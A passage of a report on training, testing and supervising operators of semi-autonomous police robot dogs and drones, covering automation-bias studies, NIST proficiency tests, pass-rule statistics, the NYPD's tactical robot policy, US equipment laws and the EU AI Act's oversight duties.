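Trainees should also see the automation fail. According to CJTTEC, robot dogs can slip on slick floors and may have difficulty moving between surfaces, such as from dry pavement to sand or shallow water. Walking the robot onto wet tiles and seeing how little warning the screen gives before the robot falls is more useful than reading about the problem in a manual.

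Mode changes are easy to miss. Suppose an operator switches off obstacle avoidance to get through a smoky room. Ten minutes later the robot is in a clear hallway, walking towards a child, and the operator expects it to stop by itself. The video looks the same in both modes, and the only sign of the change may be a small icon in a corner of the tablet. Some robot dogs have coloured body lights that show whether the motors are on or have an error, but an operator two rooms away can't see them. A trainee should be able to say from the screen at any moment which functions are on, who or what turned them on, and what would turn them off.

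A robot that loses its radio link might stop where it is, sit down or go back the way it came, depending on its settings. Each of these is sometimes wrong. A robot that sits down on a staircase blocks the officers behind it, and one that walks back may meet them coming the other way. Before sending the robot out of radio range, the trainee needs to know which behaviour the administrator has set, because there will be no way to change it afterwards.

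### Practising with automation that fails

An agency could warn trainees that the robot makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether a warning is enough. Its results cover 23 of the 24 engineering students recruited to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For roughly half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback so that they noticed the misses.

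In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly but gave no alert for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to catch that fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the groups' failure rates were similar, at 22.2% and 18.2%, presumably because the students who had only heard the warning had by then experienced a miss too.

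The last fault came with a false diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted it, and experience with misses made no difference. Those who spotted the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings earlier in the test, while the others had checked 49%.

In an earlier experiment involving two of the same researchers, Bahner and colleagues instead exposed students to false diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A robot-dog operator who has practised with software that overlooks a person may therefore still accept the label when it marks a coat on a chair as a person, so a course needs to include both errors.

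Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the false-diagnosis part with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. Half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one at the end. Of the students who had not seen one earlier, 20.4% accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging because a real robot may work well for long periods between faults, although the 20 correct diagnoses took only two hours. The early failure came during the test session itself, so the experiment is better evidence for exposing operators to failures in general than for any particular course.

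The students in this experiment accepted false diagnoses much less often than those in the 2008 one, even without earlier exposure. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of finding and managing faults by hand. If so, manual skill also helps people catch the automation's mistakes, but the experiments differed in other ways and were not designed to test this explanation.

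Checking more readings would not have prevented all of the errors. Eleven of the 88 students accepted the final false diagnosis, and five of those had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Telling trainees to "check the video" is not enough to prevent this kind of mistake. It may help to have them say aloud, before they look, what they would expect to see if the robot were wrong.

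The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", because exposure to misses cut the error rate by more than three-quarters, but nearly one student in five still missed the fault.

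Job experience doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A SWAT officer with fifteen years on the team will probably judge a hallway better than a recruit, but still needs practice in rejecting the robot's suggestions.

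None of the participants controlled a robot, and the engineering students faced nothing like a standoff. The experiments also tested participants soon after they had encountered the failures, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts for months. The percentages are not suitable for an agency's risk assessment. The basic finding is still worth acting on, because an instructor can stage most of these failures with tape over a camera or a switch on a radio relay.

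### A sample course for a robot-dog team

The course below is an example for a team of four operators. No agency has tested it, and the hours are estimates. It takes 54 hours before the first real callout, which is more than St. Petersburg's one week. A third of the time is spent on automated modes and emergencies.

| Stage | Hours | What the trainee must be able to do at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
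| Selection trial | 4 | Stop the robot and report when the picture or the task no longer makes sense |
| Classroom | 6 | Explain which functions need an order and from whom, and what the robot does on lost link |
| Basic control | 10 | Drive, climb stairs, open a door and recover from a fall, using only the robot's cameras |
| Automated modes and their limits | 10 | Name the active mode from the screen, predict where the robot will have trouble and take control in time |
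| Emergencies | 8 | Respond without prompting to lost link, a blocked camera, a fall and a wrong alert |
| Team communication | 4 | Report what is visible separately from what it may mean, and hand over control cleanly |
| Scenarios | 12 | Complete three missions, one at night, in which the instructor has hidden faults |
| Supervised deployments | Three callouts | Operate on real calls while a qualified operator watches and can take over |

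The classroom stage uses the agency's own table of functions and orders, so trainees learn the real rules from the start. The legal and data duties that all staff share need only a short introduction at this stage. Trainees learn basic control before automated modes because someone who has never manually driven the robot up stairs cannot judge whether it is climbing them properly on its own.

In the emergencies stage, the instructor announces the first fault of each kind but not later ones, so that trainees learn what a blocked camera, for example, looks like before they have to identify one themselves. The instructor also needs an independent way to stop the robot. Everyone else should keep well clear, because the robot weighs about 70 pounds and will fall down the stairs in some of these exercises.

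Communication gets four hours because the officers outside the house will act on what the operator tells them. A camera can support the report "I can see both his hands and they're empty", but not "He's unarmed". Trainees should also practise passing control to a colleague, with both people saying who has it. Denver assigns two operators to each drone, and a robot-dog team could do the same, so that one drives while the other monitors the overall situation and talks to the supervisor.

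In a training scenario, an instructor might ask a trainee to use a robot to find out how many people are inside a closed school on a weekday evening. The software flags a coat on a chair as a person and misses a role-player lying under a table in the library. When the robot reaches the far end of the corridor, the instructor switches off the radio relay. A good trainee checks the coat again, searches the library properly even without an alert, and warns the supervisor in advance that the link may drop and where the robot will stop if it does. A trainee who reports one person found and moves on has counted the coat and missed the role-player, even if they drove the robot smoothly.

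A trainee's first real deployments should be routine, such as checking an empty commercial building after a burglar alarm. Los Angeles already does this by sending its Level 1 pilots to simple daytime jobs. The qualified operator needs to be close enough to take the controller, and the trainee should know beforehand that this may happen without discussion. The agency should decide how to score these tasks, and how often to repeat them, as part of its testing programme.

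Training four people for 54 hours each takes 216 hours of staff time, and the instructor's pay is extra. A small agency may not be able to manage this alone, but neighbouring agencies with the same model of robot dog could share a course, as fire departments and law enforcement agencies in Virginia share the costs of their drone programmes. If an agency has only a week, it would do better to drop the training on advanced object handling than the training on faults, and to allow its new operators fewer kinds of job.

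### Vendor-run and agency-run training

When a robot arrives, usually only the vendor or reseller knows how to operate it. That company has probably also seen the common breakdowns, and it can bring a spare if a trainee breaks something. St. Petersburg's decision to buy training with its robot was therefore reasonable. However, CJTTEC warns that some vendors may offer no training specific to police work, and a course built for factory inspectors will not cover situations such as an armed man behind a door.

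A vendor that has just sold a robot also wants to impress the customer, and hours of watching the robot fail won't help. Vendors don't necessarily hide faults, but an agency that wants failure exercises will probably have to ask for them. The Western Australian bomb unit learned about Spot's moments of confusion by running its own exercises, based on the kind of job it does.

An agency can also train with its own radios, supervisors and local buildings. Los Angeles shows that a large department can run all its training in-house, with experienced pilots teaching and assessing new ones. The risk is that instructors' bad habits spread through the department. If a lead pilot never looks at the mode icon, the pilots they train won't either, and the lead pilot will still pass them. An examiner from another agency would help catch such habits.

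For most teams, it makes sense for the vendor to teach basic control and the technical side of the automated modes, and for the agency to teach the rest. To make this easier, the purchase contract should require the vendor to supply a list of the known conditions in which each automated function fails, a description of the lost-link settings, and a safe way to trigger faults during practice.

Training should also cover changes to the software. Scheff and colleagues recommend that a simulator use the same software and interface as the real aircraft, and that any update to one be made to the other. Their recommendation is for pilots who supervise several drones, but it applies to any robot whose interface can change with an update. An operator may have learned in training that a grey icon means obstacle avoidance is off. If an update makes the icon grey when obstacle avoidance is on, the operator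 could misread it, so somebody has to tell them about the change before the next callout.

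## Testing operators and keeping their skills current

Even after telling operators that an icon has changed, an agency needs a proficiency test to find out whether they will read it correctly on a dark staircase. A proficiency test is a repeatable, timed and scored task that measures how well an operator uses a robot. Many of the tests available to public safety agencies come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government measurement laboratory that began working on them with the Department of Homeland Security in 2005. ASTM International publishes the finished tests as standards. The tests cover driving, flying, looking and handling objects, but operators of semi-autonomous robots need other skills too.

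### How the tests work

Each test has four parts, according to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*. The apparatus is an inexpensive physical stand-in for a real task, such as a staircase or a panel of holes, that anyone can build to the same dimensions. The procedure is a script for the operator and the person running the test. The metric is quantitative, usually the number of completed repetitions and the time they took. A fault is a failure that keeps the robot from completing the repetitions, such as getting stuck on a step or a software problem at the operator's controls.

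The operator sits where they cannot see the robot, and preferably cannot hear it. They may practise while watching it directly, but during the test they must rely on the screen. This makes even a simple task much harder. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who work on the tests at NIST, warn that a robot descending stairs can have an accident if it is only 10 degrees out of line with them. A person beside the stairs would notice the angle, but the operator has to infer it from the edge of a step in the video.

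The operator then repeats the task for a set number of runs or until time is up. If the robot gets stuck, the operator may call a reset, put it back at the start and spend up to ten minutes repairing it without spare parts, but the fault stays on the score sheet. These rules come from an older document, NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, which also recommends filming the robot from at least two angles, along with the operator's screen and actions. Novices who rely on the screen alone usually misunderstand what happened, and the recording lets them step through their mistakes.

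### A peg and nine holes

The Touch/Insert test for ground robots measures how well an operator can place the tip of a robot's arm. The robot grips a peg made from a drill bit with a tape handle and faces a panel with nine oversized holes in three rows of three. The operator has to touch each hole with the peg or insert the peg into it, and each hole counts as one repetition. NIST's *Dexterity, Strength, and C-IED/EOD Tests* (2021), which covers bomb-disposal robots, allows ten minutes for each position of the panel. The panel can stand upright at heights of 60, 120 or 180 centimetres, or lie flat, with the arm reaching it from above or below.

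The robot has to stay on uneven ground throughout the test, for instance across a diagonal curb. Fully extending the arm can unbalance the robot, and an operator who watches only the peg may not notice. An agency without a separate control room can have the operator face away from the robot, as long as an observer watches for danger.

Although the panel looks nothing like a bomb, Houston and Seattle can build the same nine holes and compare their operators' results. Results on real suspicious packages would be hard to compare because every package is different. Operators can also use the pattern of their misses to decide what to practise, for example if they keep missing the bottom row.

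### A drone and twenty buckets

The drone tests use buckets with a ring inside the bottom of each. The camera captures the whole ring only when the drone is lined up with the bucket, so a single photograph shows whether the pilot had the drone in the right place, at the right height and pointing the right way.

NIST's *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023) describes a Wall test in which the drone flies 2 to 3 metres from a wall or other obstacle. Each of the four stations along the way has one bucket facing straight out and another at an angle. The pilot takes off, visits stations 1, 2, 3 and 4, goes back through 3, 2 and 1, then flies forward again through 2, 3 and 4 and lands. That makes ten positions and 20 photographs. The backtracking makes the pilot fly close to the wall in both directions.

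A photograph of an unbroken ring earns five points and one of a broken ring earns one, for a maximum of 100. The usual time limit is five minutes, and touching any object ends the trial. A pilot who photographs 14 unbroken rings and four broken ones before time runs out scores 74.

In a harder version, the pilot also reads small targets in the angled buckets. Each target has five progressively smaller rings, each with a gap, and the pilot earns a point for each gap direction called correctly. The pilot has to zoom and adjust the exposure while holding position, which is closer to searching a building. Score sheets from NIST (2024) also require the pilot to announce each movement before making it and an observer to repeat it back.

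Drone teams can adopt these tests at little expense. The smallest outdoor-style lane fits on an indoor basketball court, and the NFPA 2400 drone standard refers to the tests as job requirements, according to NIST's *Open Test Lane Forms Book* (2020). By 2021, the Civil Air Patrol and the state public safety departments of Texas and Colorado were using the tests to certify pilots, according to DRONERESPONDERS's *NIST UAS online course on FAA Safety Team (FAAST) Website* (2021).

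### Measuring the robot or the operator

A poor result on the stairs could be the fault of the robot or the person driving it. To measure the robot separately, NIST asks the manufacturer to supply an expert operator, assuming the company will pick somebody who makes its product look good. Adam Jacoff, who leads the project, described this person to Federal News Network as "any operator that makes that robot dance". The expert's result counts as 100%, and other operators can compare their own results with it if they use the same model and apparatus.

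A made-up score sheet in the NIST guide shows 27 completed stair climbs in 15 minutes, or 1.8 per minute. Suppose that is the expert's result, and a trainee on the same robot and staircase completes nine climbs in ten minutes, or 0.9 per minute. The trainee's proficiency is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50%. As an example, NIST suggests calling scores below 40% novice, 40% to 79% proficient and 80% or more expert, so this trainee would count as proficient.

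Suppose a second trainee completes 12 climbs in ten minutes, but the robot falls on three other attempts. The second trainee's rate is 1.2 climbs per minute, or 67% of the expert's, which is higher than the first trainee's. Most officers at the bottom of the stairs would still prefer the first trainee, whose robot never fell. An agency should record the share of successful attempts (nine out of nine for the first trainee, 12 out of 15 for the second) next to the rate, and should not let speed make up for falls.

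The comparison also shows when training won't help much. If the expert manages only 0.6 climbs per minute on another robot, an operator who manages 0.5 is already at 83% of the expert's rate. More practice could add very little, so an agency that needs one climb per minute needs a different robot. On the first robot, 0.5 climbs per minute would be only 28% of the expert's rate, and it would make sense for the operator to practice more.

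Agencies set their own pass marks, since NIST does not define good performance. Its drone document includes example average scores from bomb squads in ground-robot tests, 66% for military squads and 55% for civilian ones. These are illustrations and a poor basis for a national benchmark. But if they are roughly right and are percentages of the expert's score, the average technician in either group would fail a test with a pass mark of 80%.

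### What a pass proves

In NIST's capability tests, a robot passes if it completes ten repetitions without a fault. After a fault, it can continue and still pass with no more than one fault in 20 repetitions or three in 30. NIST describes this standard as 80% reliability with 80% confidence. If a robot and operator have a true success rate of 80%, and each attempt is independent and equally difficult, their total chance of passing at 10, 20 or 30 repetitions is 19.5%.

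Ten faultless test runs show, at 95% confidence, only that an operator succeeds more than about 74% of the time. If the operator's true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.74. To show a success rate of 95% with the same confidence, the operator needs 59 faultless runs, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 5%.

Demanding a perfect record has a cost as well, since good operators sometimes slip. The table gives the chance of passing for an operator who succeeds 99% of the time:

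| Pass rule | Success rate it shows at 95% confidence | Chance that a 99% operator passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 runs, no faults | About 74% | 90% |
| 29 runs, no faults | About 90% | 75% |
| 59 runs, no faults | About 95% | 55% |
| 93 runs, at most one fault | About 95% | 76% |

The 59-run rule would reject nearly half of these excellent operators. Allowing one fault in 93 runs gives equally strong evidence and rejects fewer of them, but it takes longer. At 0.9 climbs per minute, 93 climbs take about an hour and 45 minutes. That is practical for one staircase test, but not for a building search that takes 20 minutes per run.

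Ten clean runs are a reasonable condition for moving on to the next stage of training. For tasks where a failure could injure someone, the agency can keep a running total of results from ordinary practice sessions until there are enough runs to judge the operator's skill reliably. Because the total reflects average performance over months, it will understate the current skill of someone who is improving.

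An operator's total must include poor results. NIST lets robot makers repeat a test as often as they like and withhold results they consider unsuccessful, which encourages them to try difficult things. An agency should not let its operators do the same, because someone who succeeds on 80% of runs has an 11% chance of a perfect score on a single test of ten runs, but a 29% chance of at least one perfect score in three such tests.

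These calculations overstate what a pass shows. Attempts are not independent, because operators warm up and get tired, and the robot's battery runs down. Test conditions also differ from those of a callout, where the stairs may have loose carpet and somebody may be shouting. NIST argues that a robot and operator who cannot complete the relevant tests are unlikely to manage the real task, while those who can are much more likely to. The claim about those who fail seems safer than the claim about those who pass. An agency that knows a pass may mean a success rate of only 74% can plan its deployments accordingly, for example by keeping people off the stairs below the robot.

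### How quickly operators lose the skill

NIST repeatedly calls remote operation a "very perishable" skill, which seems to mean that operators get worse without practice. In its guide, NIST suggests periodic proficiency testing for this reason. But it uses the phrase without saying how quickly the skill declines, so a police chief cannot tell from it whether an operator who was good in January will still be good in March, or whether a yearly test would come far too late.

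Operators probably lose different skills at different rates. An operator might still drive smoothly after six months away but have forgotten which menu turns off obstacle avoidance. An agency can start to measure this by recording, with each test score, the number of days since the operator last practiced. A team of four won't learn much from its own scores in a year, but several agencies with the same robot could combine theirs because the test apparatus is standard.

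Agencies have to choose a rule for when operators take refresher training. The simplest is a fixed schedule, like York County's two drone training days a month. Everyone knows when to attend, and an administrator can easily check who did. But an operator just back from three months' leave gets the same session as one who flew yesterday.

A recent-use rule instead requires a certain amount of operation within a set period, such as the past 60 days. This is fairer to busy operators, but its value depends on what the agency counts as use. A guard who has supervised 20 uneventful patrols has plenty of recent use but may not have driven the robot by hand during any of them. The rule should therefore count specific actions, such as manual stair climbs and responses to a lost link, rather than hours with the robot switched on.

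The agency could also wait for a measured decline, giving each operator a short monthly test and extra training if their rate falls below, for example, 80% of their qualifying rate. This directs training to the people who need it, but only for the skills tested. A low score may also be due to bad luck or a mechanical problem. If an operator who qualified at 0.9 climbs per minute drops to 0.6, the agency should repeat the test and have a colleague drive the same robot before booking her on a course. If the colleague has slowed down too, a worn part is the more likely explanation.

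A small team can combine monthly tests, a minimum count of manual and emergency actions, and a fixed yearly requalification without much trouble. Giving each of four operators two ten-minute tests takes 80 minutes of test time a month. The minimum count covers what those tests leave out, and the requalification catches anyone the other two miss.

Some events should trigger a new test regardless of the schedule. NIST wants a robot to repeat the whole set of tests when its configuration changes, because adding an arm, for example, may make it worse at climbing stairs. Operators should also be retested when the agency fits a new attachment or installs an update that changes an automated function. Anyone who fails should come off the callout list for that task only, since an operator who can no longer insert a peg reliably may still be able to scout a hallway.

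### What the tests miss

In *Ground Robot Tests*, NIST writes that "these tests are not intended to surprise anybody" and encourages operators to practise them. This is the right approach for measuring handling skill, because surprises would make scores harder to compare. Testing whether operators notice the automation's mistakes does require surprise, because an operator who knows a mistake is coming will look for it.

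Finishing the task is also always the right choice in both tests described above. Neither test includes a hole that the operator should leave alone or an improper order that the operator should refuse. An operator who pauses because the picture looks odd completes fewer repetitions per minute and gets a lower score, even though the pause might prevent an accident on a real call.

A few NIST tests come closer. Jacoff and colleagues describe a lane where a tarpaulin on the floor can tangle the robot, and the operator has to recognise this from the screen and back out. In another test, the operator searches a dark labyrinth for particular hazard labels. Both tests require the operator to notice things, but the difficulties are physical, and the software does not give false information about them.

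NIST allows automated functions in its tests, and its guide recommends recording the percentage of time that the operator interacts with the robot as a rough measure of workload. This number is hard to interpret for a semi-autonomous robot, because an operator who touches the controls 10% of the time may be watching closely and finding nothing to correct, or may not be paying attention.

### Scoring supervision

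An agency could test supervision with the same four parts, using a short mission with a hidden fault as the apparatus. The faults below are suggestions, and each fits into a run of about five minutes:

| Hidden fault | Right response | What the scorer records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The video freezes on an empty hallway while the robot keeps walking | Stop the robot and report the lost picture | Seconds until the stop |
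| The software reports nobody in a room where a role-player is behind a curtain | Search the room before calling it clear | Whether the operator finds the person |
| The software labels an umbrella as a gun | Report what the video shows and call the label unconfirmed | The operator's words on the radio |
| The robot's planned route cuts through a neighbour's yard | Stop at the boundary and ask for a new order | Distance travelled past the boundary |
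| A commander orders the robot to pin down a suspect, played by a dummy | Refuse and cite the policy | Whether the robot moves towards the dummy |
| The battery is about to fall below the charge needed to return | Turn back, or warn the supervisor that the robot will be stranded | Charge remaining at the decision |

Most test runs should have no fault. Otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by stopping every time. The commander should also sometimes give an unusual order that the policy allows, so that an operator can't do well by refusing every unusual order.

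Suppose two operators each do 20 test runs, eight with faults and 12 without. The first catches all eight faults but also stops unnecessarily in six of the 12 normal runs. The second catches six faults and stops unnecessarily once. A single average score would hide this difference. Around a suspected bomb, the first operator's caution is probably worth the delay. In a large office building, the same caution could make a search last all night, and the officers outside might start ignoring the operator's warnings.

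Time limits should be based on the hazard. At top speed, a robot dog covers about 9 metres in three seconds, so if a child is 9 metres ahead, an operator who takes four seconds to stop it has failed. The scorer should start the clock when the fault appears on the operator's screen, which may be after the instructor triggers it. NIST's method of filming the screen and the operator's hands together would show when the fault appears and when the operator responds.

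The arithmetic from the stair test applies here too, and the results are less conclusive because there are fewer runs. Catching eight faults out of eight shows, at 95% confidence, only a detection rate above about 69%, and even that assumes all eight faults are equally easy to notice, which they won't be. These exercises can be used to identify an operator who regularly misses frozen video, but not to confirm that someone will catch nearly everything.

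After two rounds of testing, everyone on the team will know about the curtain, so instructors need a stock of faults to rotate and could exchange them with neighbouring agencies. Operators will also look harder during an announced exam than on patrol after a long run of quiet shifts. Hiding an occasional fault in an ordinary practice session would give a more realistic score, though it would probably still overstate how well operators do on patrol.

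It is unclear whether any agency scores supervision this way. Of the four training programmes compared earlier, the Los Angeles Fire Department's comes closest, because an examiner already watches each drone pilot complete three practical scenarios. In the burning-building scenario, the examiner could freeze the video feed and time how long the pilot takes to tell the incident commander that it is no longer live.

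## Compliance training for supervisors and administrators

When a drone pilot reports frozen video, the incident commander has to decide whether to wait, recall the drone or send firefighters in without a current view. Operator training doesn't prepare anyone for that decision. Operators need to know how to carry out an order and when to refuse it, while the authorising supervisor has to judge whether the facts justify the order, and the administrator has to make sure that accounts, settings and software match the written policy. Supervisors and administrators don't need to be able to drive the robot up a staircase, but an hour at the controls would show them how limited the camera's view is.

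Agencies may be neglecting this kind of training. In *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), the National Policing Institute, a US research group, reports that 44% of the agencies at its April 2026 roundtable had given nobody AI-specific training, although 83% had formally deployed an AI tool. This is thin evidence. Leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, attended by invitation, Microsoft helped pay for the event, and the discussion covered software such as report-writing tools rather than robots. The percentages also don't fit 13 agencies, since six out of 13 is 46%. They do fit 18 answers, so the institute may have counted people instead.

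The National Policing Institute recommends training procurement staff first, then commanders, then supervisors, with frontline staff learning throughout. That order also suits robots, because if nobody asks before signing the contract whether the agency can switch off a function, the administrator may find out later that it can't.

### Turning a policy into training

The New York City Police Department's public policy on tactical robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), is a good basis for a course because it is specific about most things. It covers Digidog (the department's Boston Dynamics robot dog), PackBot, and Avatar, a 25-pound tracked robot. Officers may use them for search and rescue, hostage and barricade incidents, hazardous materials, counterterrorism, and evidence searches in places that people cannot reach. The policy prohibits using them for surveillance, routine patrol with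 officers, traffic enforcement, crowd control, or immobilising a vehicle or suspect. It also prohibits weapons, facial recognition and other biometrics.

A supervisor from one of two specialist units, the Emergency Services Unit or the Technical Assistance Response Unit, decides whether a robot is appropriate. An agency could turn the main provisions into exercises like these:

| Provision in the NYPD policy | What the trainee should be able to do |
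| --- | --- |
| Prohibited uses | Sort ten short requests into permitted and prohibited, and rewrite one that mixes the two |
| Continuous manual control | Say what the operator controls, what the robot does by itself and what happens if the link drops |
| Approval by a specialist supervisor | Name who can approve a deployment tonight, and give the reason for approving or refusing it |
| Access that depends on assignment | Close a transferred officer's account and confirm that the old login no longer works |
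| Deployment log | Fill in an entry from a mock incident and find the mistake in someone else's |

Applying the list to actual requests is harder than memorising it. Suppose a commander at a demonstration asks for the robot dog to inspect an abandoned bag, which the policy allows. If the robot then stays with its camera facing the crowd, the deployment has become surveillance or crowd control, even though nobody made a new decision. Supervisors should learn to approve both a purpose and an end point, such as "inspect the bag, then come back".

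Some provisions are hard to reconcile. The policy lists hazardous-material incidents among the permitted uses and gives the lifting capacity of PackBot's arm as 44 pounds, but its safety section says not to use the robots to transport hazardous materials or people. Read literally, this would stop a robot from carrying a leaking canister out of a subway station or dragging an injured person out of a hallway. The wording looks like a manufacturer's general warning, and the department may not have meant it to apply to rescues. Supervisors need an answer from the department's lawyers before such an incident occurs.

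Training should also explain what "manual" means. According to the NYPD, operators stay at the scene and keep continuous control of the robot's movement and functions. But a robot dog still places its own feet, and Digidog has a separate mode for stairs. The policy doesn't mention obstacle avoidance, but it lists signal loss as a cause of falls. An operator can't keep continuous control without a signal, so before approving a deployment into a basement, the supervisor should ask what the robot will do if it loses its signal.

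The log records the date, time, location, purpose, operator and authorising officer. But the policy doesn't require an entry when a supervisor refuses a request, or a record of when and why a robot is withdrawn. Training could teach supervisors to record these too, which would take about a minute.

### Emergencies, force and withdrawal

The NYPD does not seek court authorisation for its tactical robots because, it says, it uses them only in "limited and exigent circumstances". But the emergency exception to the warrant rule applies only if there is an emergency in the particular case, so a general policy statement is not enough to meet it.

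Suppose detectives believe that a gun is in the crawl space under a private house, and everyone who lives there is in custody. A robot is the right tool for the crawl space, but officers could guard the house while a judge considers a warrant. A supervisor who has learned only that robots don't need court authorisation may never think to request a warrant. It would be better to teach supervisors to ask what would happen to someone's safety, or to the evidence, in the time it takes to get one.

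The reason for having a robot in a house may end with the emergency, such as when a barricaded man has surrendered and his family is outside. The operator is busy with the controls and may keep looking around because nobody has said to stop. The supervisor has to notice that the situation has changed and call the robot back.

Because the policy settles the disputes over armed robots, training on force can concentrate on indirect force. For example, a commander might suggest parking the robot against a bedroom door to keep a suspect inside. This involves no weapon, but it would probably count as immobilising the suspect, which the policy prohibits.

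A malfunction is another reason to withdraw. The NYPD has a separate policy, also called *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), for Throwbots, 1.3-pound robots that officers can throw through a window. In it, the department warns that excessive lag or unexplained movement may mean a technical failure or unauthorised use of the frequency by someone else, and that continuing after signs of a malfunction is a significant safety risk. Supervisors will be tempted to continue when the robot is two metres from the door they want to see behind. They should also learn that driving a faulty robot back isn't always the safest way to withdraw it. If it is twitching next to an injured person, it may be better to stop it and leave it there.

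### What administrators have to know

An administrator's mistakes can go unnoticed for months. The NYPD ties access to an officer's assignment and withdraws it when the officer no longer needs it for that assignment. This works only if someone tells the administrator about transfers and each officer has a personal login. If a team shares one password, the administrator can't remove one person without locking everyone out, and the audit log (the time-stamped record of commands and system events) can't show who was driving the robot.

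Training records should also control access to the robot. An operator whose qualification has lapsed should not be able to start it, but the account must not close during a deployment. The administrator can set the account to block the next login, and warn the operator and supervisor a few weeks before the qualification lapses.

The department says that it does not record or keep video, sound or sensor data from its tactical robots, although the robots may be able to record, depending on their configuration. An administrator therefore has to check that recording is off on both the robot and the tablet after every repair and update. This policy protects the privacy of people whose homes the robot enters, but it also means that no footage will be available to anyone reviewing a deployment, or to a court if the camera shows a shooting.

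Vendors need access for repairs. The NYPD follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access the job requires. A trainee administrator could practise by opening an account for a technician repairing one robot, limiting it to that robot, and closing it when the repair is done. The trainee should also find out whether the manufacturer has any access that doesn't pass through the agency's own accounts, such as the ability to shut a robot down remotely.

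New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires the police to send the city's Department of Investigation a list every six months of the surveillance technologies they have acquired or stopped using. The police must include the access and retention terms of any contracts they signed for that equipment during the period. Investigators can also request a full inventory showing what each technology does, what data it collects and which unit controls the data. Administrators cannot complete that inventory unless they know what each attachment records.

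### What American laws require agencies to say about training

The New York policy is vague about training. Officers who use tactical robots receive "command-level training", which presumably means that their own unit provides it. The public text doesn't specify training hours, a test or a refresher interval, and it describes no separate course for supervisors or administrators. Internal documents may give more detail. The NYPD uses the same phrase in its policy for Throwbots, which weigh about as much as a shoe, so the public can't tell whether a 70-pound robot dog requires any more training than a Throwbot.

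New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the city's police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025) amended the Act and gave the police 270 days to bring their policies into line, which is why the department wrote a separate policy for tactical robots. Each policy must state "whether any training is required", so a department could comply by answering yes.

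The Act requires more detail on other subjects. The police must describe any restrictions on use, whether they seek court authorisation, who outside the department can see the data, and how they check compliance. For a new and distinct technology, they must publish a proposed policy at least 90 days before using it, and the public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments, but the council doesn't vote on the policy.

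California goes further in both respects. AB 481, the equipment law behind San Francisco's vote on robots, requires the governing body to approve the policy. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the policy must state the training that anyone must complete before using each type of equipment. The training's stated purpose includes protecting civil rights and ensuring that people follow the policy, so a course that covers only driving the robot does not seem to be enough. "Type" means a manufacturer's model number, so a department with a Spot and a PackBot needs an entry for each.

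AB 481 does not set a number of training hours. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) includes a sample table with a row for required training, where an agency can describe the training or cite other policies that do. Citing another policy helps little if that policy is just as vague. It is unclear whether a supervisor who approves a deployment is "using" the robot, but an agency can avoid the question by naming supervisors and administrators in the training row.

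An agency should check whether AB 481 covers its robots. The law lists unmanned, remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles but excludes "general equipment" that the federal Defense Logistics Agency has not designated as prohibited or controlled. A self-driving patrol robot might not count as remotely piloted. LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481* notes that the state changed the definition of military equipment in 2024, so older advice may be wrong. Fire departments are not on the law's list of agencies. In other states, police may have to follow local surveillance ordinances, which CJTTEC says more than 20 US jurisdictions had passed by early 2022.

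Neither law prevents an agency from publishing a better policy. For example, the policy could say, "Supervisors complete six hours of training and pass a test before approving a deployment. They repeat the test every year and after any change to this policy." Anyone could then check whether the agency had met these requirements.

### The EU AI Act

European agencies have separate duties under the AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act calls organisations that use an AI system "deployers". VDE, a German technology association, points out that the definition includes public authorities, so police forces and fire services count as deployers.

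Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Commission wanted to shift this duty to itself and the member states, but the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept a weaker version for organisations. They must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), this means documenting training but not certifying each person's competence.

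Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 is mainly about design. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, the system must allow human oversight while it runs, not just afterwards. The people overseeing it should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers, in this case the agencies, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. The guard who could not end a patrol without the site manager would lack that authority, however well trained he was. Agencies must also use the system according to its instructions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must suspend use and inform the provider, the distributor and the regulator if using the system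 may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

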